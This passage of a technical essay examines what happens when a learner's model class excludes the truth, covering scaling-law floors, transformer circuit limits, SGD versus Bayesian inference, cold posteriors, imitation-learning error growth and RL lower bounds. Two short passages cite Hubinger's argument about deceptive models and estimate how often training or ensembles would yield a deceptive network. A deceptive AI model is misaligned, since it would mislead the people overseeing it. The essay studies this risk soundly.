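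*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the floor more cautiously, as an assumption to vary. Its working value is 0.593 bits per byte of text, extrapolated from publicly released models. The lowest loss among its reference models is 0.638, achieved by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. If the working value is right, that model's total loss over 4,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 tokens of English) is about 120 nats higher than the truth's. If the floor is instead 0.638, the model has already reached it, and the data don't settle which value is right.

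The estimate of irreducible loss also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds that a formula called Farseer puts the irreducible loss of code near zero, while the Chinchilla formula makes it much larger. The paper defends the low value by pointing out that almost every long passage in a finite collection occurs only once, so the token that follows it is fixed. But in a written record of coin flips, a long enough run also has only one continuation, and the next flip of the coin is still random. The argument concerns the entropy of the collection, and a network that reached zero loss on it might only have memorized it.

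The Chinchilla formula may also be less accurate for networks much larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula matched the original experiments well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the training runs that used less computation, it predicted the larger runs less well, and the errors grew as the difference in computation increased. This is a reason to doubt calculations about networks thousands of times larger than any in the data, including the one above for 30 quadrillion parameters. The fits show that larger networks kept getting closer to the truth over the range researchers tested, but not how much error would remain however large the networks became.

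### What an average loss conceals

Even an exact measure of the distance between a network and the truth would be an average. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models the reducible loss as a sum over patterns in the data, each weighted by how often it occurs. A few patterns are common and many are rare. In this model, scaling helps because larger networks learn rarer patterns.

A network can be very wrong about a rare pattern with almost no effect on its average loss. Suppose a pattern occurs once in a million tokens, and the network gives the right continuation a probability about 22,000 times too low, which adds 10 nats of loss each time. This raises the average by 0.00001 nats per token, less than a thousandth of the loss attributed to Chinchilla's limited size. An agent that processes a million tokens a day would meet the pattern about once a day. How much the error matters depends on what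 the agent does with the prediction.

A lower average loss doesn't guarantee improvement everywhere. Chinchilla had a lower loss than DeepMind's earlier, larger model Gopher on every part of a varied collection of text, and it averaged 67.6 per cent on a set of 57 exam subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. But it did worse in four of those subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent and Gopher scored 37. Differences this small could be chance.

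### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The scaling fits don't identify any particular truth that networks fail to contain, but complexity theory comes closer to doing so. Most language models are transformers, which process all their input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what such a network can compute in one pass, whatever its weights.

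If a transformer's numbers have a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, each layer mainly combines short numbers from across the input. A shallow circuit can do this with threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives one circuit that computes the same function as the transformer. Its depth stays the same however long the input is, and its number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. The transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this limit to precision far higher than anyone could use in practice.

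Suppose a text lists a series of swaps among five cups and then gives their final order. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a tiny program can follow the swaps one by one. But most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't include this problem. If they are right, no transformer can give the correct order in one pass for lists of every length, so the true process is outside the implicit class even though it is simple and takes little compute to run. A network that gave every order the same probability would lose ln(120), about 4.8 nats, on the answer.

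The limit applies only to long enough inputs, so a transformer may handle every list it is given in practice. It also concerns exact solutions, and an approximate answer is sometimes good enough. Finally, it rests on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. They consider connecting such results with the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge.

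Written-out reasoning, known as chain of thought, relaxes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed, finite number of states, including the cups. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. The proofs that transformers gain these abilities use a slightly modified design. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that a transformer using numbers of constant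 precision can do the work of any circuit with T gates by writing T steps.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them. Each step in a chain of thought also requires another pass through the network, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running polynomially many passes of a large model is probably infeasible in practice. Kosoy's argument from computation therefore still applies. Chain of thought lets an agent use hypotheses that a single pass could not compute, but only if it has enough time to run them.

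## Does gradient descent act like a Bayesian, or find the best network available?

A network's implicit class may contain a good predictor that training never finds. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each intended to lower the loss on a random batch of data. Researchers describe SGD either as finding a network close to the best in the class or as behaving roughly like a Bayesian. On the second description, the probability that training ends at a given function is roughly that function's posterior probability.

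If the hypothesis class contains the truth, both descriptions lead to the same predictions given enough data, because the posterior concentrates on the truth, which is also the best hypothesis in the class. If the class doesn't contain the truth, the predictions can differ, and proofs that misspecified Bayesians go wrong apply to neural networks only if SGD resembles Bayesian updating.

### What changes when the truth is missing

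Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or that it lands heads three quarters of the time, but the coin is fair. Either hypothesis has an expected loss of about 0.84 nats per flip. Averaging the two with equal weight predicts heads with probability one half, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.69 nats.

A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the two coins triples the odds in favour of the second coin after each head, and triples the odds in favour of the first after each tail. After 100 flips, there is typically a surplus of about ten heads or ten tails, which makes the odds about 3¹⁰, or 59,000, to one. The Bayesian is by then almost certain of one wrong coin, and will later become almost certain of the other. In the long run, the Bayesian's average loss is 0.84, the same as for either coin alone.

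*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) proves a general version of this for independent data. Under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the single member of the class with the lowest expected loss, even when an average of several members would predict better. This happens because the posterior depends on how well each member predicts alone, so it doesn't account for the gain from combining members that disagree. In the coin example, the members' average loss is 0.84 whatever their weights, but the loss of their combined prediction ranges from 0.84 down to 0.69, depending on the weights.

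Masegosa designed training methods that do reward it and tested them on networks with 20 hidden units and two sets of small images. The new methods mostly predicted better than the standard versions, but on CIFAR10 classification one family did no better than a single network.

The posterior may also fail to settle on the best member. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, revised 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen generated data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was noise around zero, while on tails both were exactly zero. The learner's hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. The best hypothesis is the flat line y = 0, which is also among the simplest. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated polynomials, and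 its predictions of y had a large squared error.

The points at zero caused the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out of the training data, Bayesian updating worked well. It also worked when they kept the points but gave every observation about 0.4 of its usual weight.

No single hypothesis in the class can have less noise at zero than elsewhere, but a mixture can imitate lower noise there by combining curves that agree near zero and disagree away from it. The mixture therefore predicts better than the flat line in log loss, but its average curve has higher squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that for someone interested in log loss, "standard Bayes is just fine". They add that more study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data.

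Masegosa argues that the posterior concentrates too much, while Grünwald and van Ommen argue that it concentrates too little. Both can be right, because Masegosa scores the combined prediction by log loss, while the predictions in the polynomial example are poor when measured by squared error. So for an agent with a misspecified model, it matters whether the loss used in training is also the one relevant to its decisions.

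### How SGD moves near a minimum

With a constant learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step), SGD approaches a minimum of the loss and then keeps bouncing around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, or slope. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows when the distribution of the networks SGD visits while bouncing matches a Bayesian posterior.

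With a single weight, let a be the curvature of the loss at the minimum, c the variance of the gradient between training examples, N the number of examples, S the batch size and ε the learning rate. The weight's variance is then

$$\frac{\epsilon c}{2aS}\ \text{ under SGD}, \qquad \frac{1}{Na}\ \text{ under the posterior}.$$

The two are equal if the learning rate ε is 2S/(Nc). With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and c = 1, ε is 0.004.

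With more weights, one learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Suppose there are two weights, with gradient variances of 1 and 100. At the best single learning rate, the first weight's variance is only about 2 per cent of its posterior variance, and the second's is almost twice its posterior variance. An exact match requires rescaling the steps with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 100 million weights, that matrix has 10¹⁶ entries.

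The derivation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian and stays constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl. These assumptions held well in tests on linear and logistic regression. Mandt and colleagues say the assumptions often fail early in training, before SGD reaches a minimum. So the theory describes how SGD spreads out around one minimum but not how it gets there.

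*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that every SGD step is also a small Bayesian update. If we start with a Gaussian centred on the current weights and multiply it by exp(−η g·w), where η is the step size, g the gradient and w the weights, the new Gaussian is centred exactly on the weights SGD would move to. This holds for any gradient, so it isn't evidence about whether a trained network resembles a draw from the posterior. The Gaussian also keeps its original width after every step, whereas a posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates.

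Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, noted that Bayesian probability favours broad minima over narrow ones of equal depth, because more settings of the weights around a broad minimum fit the data. If one minimum has four times the curvature of another in each of 20 directions, it is half as wide in each, so it has about a millionth of the probability. They proposed that the noise from small batches helps SGD escape narrow minima. The amount of noise is roughly εN/S, where ε is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and S is the batch size, so they predicted that the best batch size would grow in proportion to both ε and N.

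They tested this on handwritten digits using a network with 800 hidden units. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over a hundredfold range. It was also proportional to the number of examples once there were about 20,000. This is good evidence that noise affects which minimum SGD finds, but SGD could favour broad minima without reaching each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

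Smith and Le's experiment with random labels shows how Bayesian reasoning differs from lowering the training loss. With little regularization (a penalty on large weights), a logistic regression memorized 800 randomly labelled digits. Smith and Le then used the training data alone to calculate the probability of those labels under the model, averaged over its possible weights. At every strength of regularization they tried, the labels were more probable under random guessing. A Bayesian comparing the two models would therefore have chosen random guessing, even though the regression could fit every label.

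### How often SGD reaches each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD directly with the posterior. They defined a function as the list of labels a network gives to a small test set. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then tested on 100 more. The test images can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways, and Mingard and colleagues held that a network this large could produce any of these labellings while fitting the training data perfectly.

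To estimate how often SGD reaches each function, they trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run when it fitted every training label, and counted how many runs produced each function. They estimated the posterior probability of the same functions by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes a Bayesian neural network with infinitely wide layers. Among functions that fit the training data, a function's posterior probability is proportional to the chance that random, untrained weights would produce it.

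The two sets of frequencies were close, typically differing by less than a factor of ten for the most common functions, although a typical fitting function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability in both. The average error on the test images was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though often looser, agreement for several variants of SGD and for other tasks, including a convolutional network classifying pictures of clothes and a recurrent network classifying film reviews.

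The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 per cent of the training labels. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 per cent of SGD's. SGD's average error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the posterior. They suggest that SGD follows the posterior only when some functions are vastly more probable than others, and noisy labels reduce those differences. This matters for non-realizable problems because a process that a network can't represent may act partly like random noise.

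Training details also changed the results. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error on the digits rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 to 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this difference. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as secondary, which is fair if the question is why networks generalize at all. But someone relying on an agent might care a great deal if its error rate more than doubles.

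*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. Adding the right kind of noise to SGD gives Langevin dynamics, which samples from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. The paper instead suggests a weaker claim, that the architecture makes simple functions common among the possible weight settings and the optimizer picks fairly evenly among the settings with low loss.

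*Almost Bayesian* (2025) tests a similar idea using singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory's local learning coefficient is lower where a larger share of the nearby weights have almost the same loss. When many identical networks were trained to separate two crescents of points, SGD tended to end in regions with low coefficients. It favoured one group of solutions more than the approximate posterior did. The two agreed almost entirely after tempering, which raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. But the amount of tempering was chosen by comparing the theory with SGD's results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match predicted in advance.

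For transformers, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how copy heads, components that copy earlier tokens, emerge. It notes that training without noise can stay forever in the valley of the loss where it started, so it can differ from a posterior with very little noise. Even a little noise would eventually make training spend time in every valley in proportion to its posterior probability, though this could take far longer than any real training run. Nobody is likely to repeat Mingard's comparison on a large language model, because it would require training the model at least 10,000 times.

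### Why colder posteriors predicted better

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) asked whether the posterior is worth imitating. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T for different values of a temperature T, sampled many networks from the result, and averaged their predictions. T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and T = 1/10 has the same effect as repeating every observation ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

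At T = 1, the average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, on both CIFAR10 images and film reviews. Lowering the temperature improved its predictions, which researchers call the cold-posterior effect. On the images, temperatures below 1/10 did much better than T = 1, and even at T = 1/10,000 the average beat a single SGD network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

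SGD's networks did better than the Bayesian average, which suggests that they were not typical draws from the posterior. The log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions, so a typical draw should do no better than the Bayesian average. The comparison favoured SGD somewhat, because Wenzel and colleagues tuned it separately on the images and reported its best test-set result on the reviews.

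They also checked whether their sampling method caused the effect. When they generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so that the Bayesian model was correct, T = 1 gave the best predictions. The sampling also agreed closely with a slower, more exact method. On real data, the prior looked doubtful, because networks with weights drawn from it put almost all the images into the same few categories. But changing how widely the prior spread the weights didn't remove the effect.

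*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) offered another explanation, that the usual priors imply much more label noise than carefully labelled datasets contain. When people relabelling an image would almost always choose the same label, one label is stronger evidence than the model assumes, and cooling corrects for this.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, blamed data augmentation, which means training on flipped or shifted copies of each image. These copies aren't independent observations, so it's unclear how much evidence they should count for. The team left augmentation out and used a more exact sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which calculates each gradient from the whole training set. Producing one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, and they ran the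 method on 512 specialized chips.

Without augmentation, they found little evidence that cooling helped. The Bayesian average at T = 1 beat both standard training and ensembles of separately trained networks, although it did surprisingly badly on data distributed differently from the training data. These results undermine the idea that the Bayesian posterior is a poor predictor in general, but they don't show that SGD samples from it. The ensembles' predictions differed noticeably from the posterior's.

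Augmentation probably isn't the whole explanation either. Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect on film reviews without using augmentation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work in which the effect persisted with a formula that accounts for augmentation properly. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it doesn't follow the training data closely enough. Misspecification alone can't explain this, since it can make a Bayesian model either underfit or overfit.

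The effect also occurs in agents. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian Q-learning agents on small versions of Atari games. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the future reward of each action. The paper compared five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, and agents with lower temperatures generally did better.

These results don't show that networks suffer because the truth lies outside the model. Grünwald and van Ommen fixed their misspecified regression by giving each observation less weight, while cooling gives each one more. Wenzel's prior gave some density to every setting of the weights, so it excluded no function that the network could compute, but it may have given the good functions too little probability.

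### Does training find the best network?

Finding the best network is computationally hard in the worst case. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But the hard cases are specially constructed. On real data, large networks often reach a training loss near zero, and Zhang and colleagues showed that they can do so even when the labels are random. Extra parameters seem to make the search easier, because many more settings of the weights then fit the data.

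A network with near-zero training loss isn't necessarily the best in its class. In Mingard's digit experiment, all of the roughly 10³⁰ functions fitted the training labels perfectly, but more than half would misclassify between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images, and only about one in 10²⁵ would misclassify three or fewer. SGD reliably found functions in that last group, so something other than the training loss must have led it to them.

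Language models trained on each text only once are closer to the best-in-class description. Each batch contains text the model hasn't trained on, so its loss on that batch estimates its expected loss. The best network is the one with the lowest expected loss, so SGD lowers approximately the same quantity that the best network minimizes. But nobody can measure how far training falls short of the best network of a given size.

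In the digit experiment, simplicity bias accounts for much of the selection. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the share of inputs for which a small change would alter the label. Simpler functions made fewer errors on the digits and had a higher posterior probability. The architecture also affects this bias. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling to the clothing network, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. The most accurate function they had found then became more common both in the posterior and in training.

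Simplicity bias helps when the truth, or something close to it, is simple for that architecture, but it doesn't guarantee a good approximation to a complicated truth. If several simple functions fit the training data about equally well, simplicity alone may not favour the one that works in new situations. Hubinger's argument about deception relies on this possibility, since he expects a deceptive model to be simpler than an aligned one.

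Even if SGD were a perfect Bayesian sampler, ordinary training would produce only one draw, but the ln(1/w) bound applies to the whole mixture. If the two coins have equal weight, the mixture predicts heads with probability one half, while a single draw predicts either one quarter or three quarters. In the earlier example of a deceptive model with twice the weight of an aligned one, a perfect sampler would return the deceptive model two times in three, and nobody could tell from that network alone that another model fitted just as well.

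Training several networks from different starting weights recovers some of this information. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of such ensembles were about as close to the posterior's as those of standard Langevin dynamics. But an ensemble can only reveal a disagreement if it includes both models. If each of five independently drawn networks had a two-in-three chance of being deceptive, all five would be deceptive about 13 per cent of the time.

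## Does the best available predictor make a good agent?

Suppose training finds a network close to the best in its class. If the network only observes and predicts, learning theory provides a strong guarantee, even if the class doesn't contain the truth. Most of the conditions for that guarantee fail once the network starts to act.

### What the agnostic guarantee needs

Theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it assumes nothing about the process that produced the data. Take a class of M predictors, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent examples from a single source. The learner picks the predictor ĥ with the lowest average loss on the examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

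$$L(\hat h) \le \min_{h} L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}},$$

where L is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. With a million predictors, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin over the best in the class is about 0.02. The proof works because, with enough examples, every predictor's average loss is close to its expected loss.

*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites the classical result that agnostic learning of an infinite class of yes-or-no classifiers is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Networks that can memorize random labels have such a high VC dimension that the resulting margin is useless. But developers can still apply the version for finite classes to a handful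 of trained networks by comparing them on fresh test data.

The guarantee also requires that the examples be independent, that the predictor face the same source in use, and that the learner be able to work out the loss each predictor would have had on each example. Changes in the world can break the second requirement whatever the agent does, but acting can break all three. An agent sees only the reward for the action it took, so it may be unable to work out the loss of a policy that would have acted differently. Its actions also affect which states it meets next, so successive states depend on each other and different policies meet different states. This makes "best in class" ambiguous, because the policy that makes the fewest errors on the states another policy meets may make many more on the states it meets itself.

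### How small errors grow

The problem is easiest to see in imitation learning, where a network learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of an expert, and on those drives it would choose a different action from the expert at an average of one step in 1,000. Each drive has 100 steps, and a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. If a wrong action had no effect on later steps, the expected extra penalty would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per drive. But *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when wrong actions do affect later steps, the extra penalty can grow with the square of the number of steps. Here the worst case is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much.

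The average number of wrong actions per drive can reach 10 if all the errors on the expert's route fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over the 100 steps of that route allows a 10 per cent chance of an error at the first step and none at the others. If that error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, the network has no training data for what it sees and may do everything wrong from then on, which would mean 100 wrong actions in one drive out of ten. If errors are equally likely at every step, the reasoning in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an average of about 4.9 wrong actions, because the car has usually covered part of the route before it gets lost.

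Non-realizability matters here because it limits how low the error rate can go. If the model class contains the expert's policy, enough data and good training can bring the rate close to zero, and the total error can then stay small even if it grows with the square of the number of steps. But a network that receives only the current camera image can't fully copy an expert who remembers the last road sign, however long it trains. Its remaining errors may be rare on the expert's drives and still ruin a long drive with the network in control.

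*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network first trains on the expert's drives. Then the network drives, and the expert records what he or she would have done in each state it reaches. The network trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. If the car tends to drift onto the verge, the next round of training includes examples of how to steer back.

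With enough rounds and data, DAgger limits the extra cost to roughly uTε. T is the number of steps, ε is now the error rate on states the learner itself visits, and u is the most one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5 and ε is still 0.001, the limit is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u is about 100, and the limit is 10 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise concludes that, in the worst case, algorithms that can query an expert do no better than plain copying.

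DAgger also changes which network counts as the best. A small network might be able to copy the expert well in the middle of the road, but not both there and on the verge. Its ε would then be higher than its error rate on the expert's drives. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

### Why longer texts can be worse

A language model that learns to predict the next token is an imitation learner. The experts are the people who wrote its training text, and the state is the text so far. When the model writes, it continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything people wrote. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) cites Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, among those who have speculated that this is a fundamental limitation.

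Rohatgi and colleagues find that the answer depends on realizability. If one of the candidate models matches the true source of the texts, the trained model's error over a whole text has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the text's length. With a million candidates and 100,000 training texts, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the expected quality of the trained model's texts, scored on any scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.02 of the true source's, whether the texts are 100 tokens long or 100,000.

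When the model class doesn't contain the true distribution, next-token training can select a model whose error grows with text length, even though the class contains a much better one. Suppose the class has only two models. Model A matches the true distribution on 99 prompts in 100, but on the other its loss is 1 nat per token higher than the true distribution's. Model B's loss is 0.005 nats per token higher on every prompt. A's average extra loss is 0.01 nats per token, twice B's, so training selects B. But over 2,000 tokens, B's extra loss adds up to 10 nats on every prompt. If B's errors are spread evenly, that is enough to distinguish almost all of its texts from real ones, while A's texts would still be perfect for 99 prompts in 100.

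Rohatgi and colleagues show that the training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. A different statistical method keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best model's at any length, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can have error that grows in proportion to length. They also prove that, if a standard conjecture in cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can do much better in general, even for a simple class of models with fixed features.

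### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A model can predict its training data perfectly and still be a bad agent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

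In these records, the expert always finds the prize. The model correctly gives each box a probability of one half before the expert chooses, and afterwards predicts with certainty that the chosen box holds the prize. But if the model makes the choice, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with the same certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own action as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert knew.

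Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model then observes. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The first is right for an expert's action, and the second for the model's own action, which it chose without knowing θ. The "do" marks an intervention. Because the agent sets the action itself, the action carries no information about its hidden causes, but the agent can still learn from the results.

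The error can even make a model more likely to repeat a choice that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the model counts its choice as the expert's, the probability instead rises to 33 per cent, so the model becomes more likely to pick machine 3 again. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, models that made this error settled on a wrong machine. With the correct update, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine.

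A larger network doesn't help, because Ortega and colleagues say that the bias remains "no matter how expressive the agent model is" and however much data it has. The prediction problem can be fully realizable, with a hypothesis class that contains the exact process that produced the records. The problem arises when the agent uses correct predictions about the expert's games to choose moves in its own.

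To fix this, the model can choose the actions during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done at each step. This resembles DAgger, although DAgger's purpose is to cover unfamiliar states. Records of only the expert's actions and their results aren't always enough, because they don't include what would have happened after a different action.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can observe. A language model that writes "the file is in the downloads folder" may continue as if the writer had checked. If it then opens the folder, it can see what is there and correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Reinforcement learning should also reduce it, because the rewards depend on what the agent's own actions achieve.

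### What reinforcement-learning theory rules out

A reinforcement learning agent may have no expert to copy, so it has to find good actions by trying them. Jia and colleagues study the agnostic version of this problem, in which the agent only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in its class. They write that realizability "rarely holds in practice" and that even mild misspecification can destroy theoretical guarantees. Without further assumptions, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an agent makes 30 left-or-right choices and only one of the roughly one billion possible sequences earns a reward, it may need hundreds of millions of attempts to find it.

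Good features, which a deep network can supply, may not be enough to solve this problem. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on a tree of choices like this one. They gave every state d features, such that a weighted sum of them predicts each action's value (the total reward that will follow it) to within a small error. If the error is larger than roughly √(H/d), where H is the number of steps, the agent may still need exponentially many attempts. With 100 steps and 10,000 features, that threshold is about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

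In the proof, each state's features form a random direction in a space of many dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular to each other. The right weights are the features of the rewarding state, which give a value near 1 for that state and near 0 for all the others. But the agent can't work out those weights without first finding the reward. Even a complete map of the tree doesn't help, because it doesn't show where the reward is.

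Here the difficulty does come from non-realizability. Du and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in a fully deterministic environment, an agent can learn efficiently if a weighted sum of its features gives the action values exactly. Even a small approximation error can make efficient learning impossible.

Du and colleagues say their bounds are "not pathological", because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. But the tree itself is unusual, because an agent gets no reward for getting close, and reaching one ending teaches it almost nothing about the others. A programming agent, by contrast, gets error messages and partial test results. Du and colleagues also note that watching an expert can remove the need for exponentially many samples, and language-model agents start out trained on a great deal of human text.

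Approximation also does less harm if the agent accepts a somewhat worse policy. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) reports that later work found an efficient method for agents that have a simulator and d features that fit the action values of every policy to within ε. The method finds a policy within about √d·ε of the best. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, that is about 0.01, ignoring factors that depend on the task's length. If the agent must find a policy within ε of the best, the work required is exponential again.

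However, a hypothesis class that includes the truth doesn't always help. Weisz and colleagues assume that a weighted sum of known features gives the best policy's action values exactly, and that the agent has a simulator. They prove that the agent may still need a number of simulator queries that grows exponentially with either the number of features or the length of the task. In their environments, every state has a huge number of actions. One is better than the rest, but its advantage at the last step is so small that randomness in the rewards hides it. A language-model agent also has a huge number of possible actions, since it can write any text, but in most tasks many different texts would work.

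Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn only from existing records. In their first result, the agent has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for any given policy, and the records cover everything that any policy could reach. The number of records it needs can still grow with the cube root of the number of states. In a world with 10³⁰ states, that is on the order of ten billion records. The difficulty arises because records of states that no policy can reach create misleading correlations. In a second result, every record could have come from a real policy, but the bound is more complicated.

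An agent that could act could easily solve Foster's problem by following each of the two candidate functions in turn and comparing the rewards. The result is therefore most relevant where experiments are dangerous or expensive, as in medicine. Even there, similar patients often respond similarly, whereas in the worst-case environments, experience with earlier states may not help with a new one.

For policies in general, Jia and colleagues measure how hard a class is to learn by its spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs its policies can reach at a single step in any one deterministic environment. If the agent can reset a simulator, it needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the spanning capacity. If it can't, even a class with a fairly small capacity can be too hard, because the agent may face a new puzzle every time and never get to retry one.

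Neural networks have about the worst possible spanning capacity. With Zhang and colleagues' construction, a network with 3,272 parameters can follow any path through a task with 100 two-way choices and inputs of 3,072 values. Together, such networks can reach all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) endings. No useful guarantee can cover every environment for a class like this, so when network agents learn quickly, their speed must come partly from the environments or from knowledge the agents start with.

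### Agents that finish long tasks

If errors generally compounded as in the worst case, agents would be useless for long tasks. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks and measures how long human experts take to do the same work. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

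Suppose an agent had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. To complete half of all 16-hour tasks, it could make only about one such mistake per 1,400 minutes. It could make many more mistakes than that if it corrected most of them. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Such work gives an agent many chances to notice what went wrong, so a single mistake does little lasting harm (in DAgger's terms, u is small).

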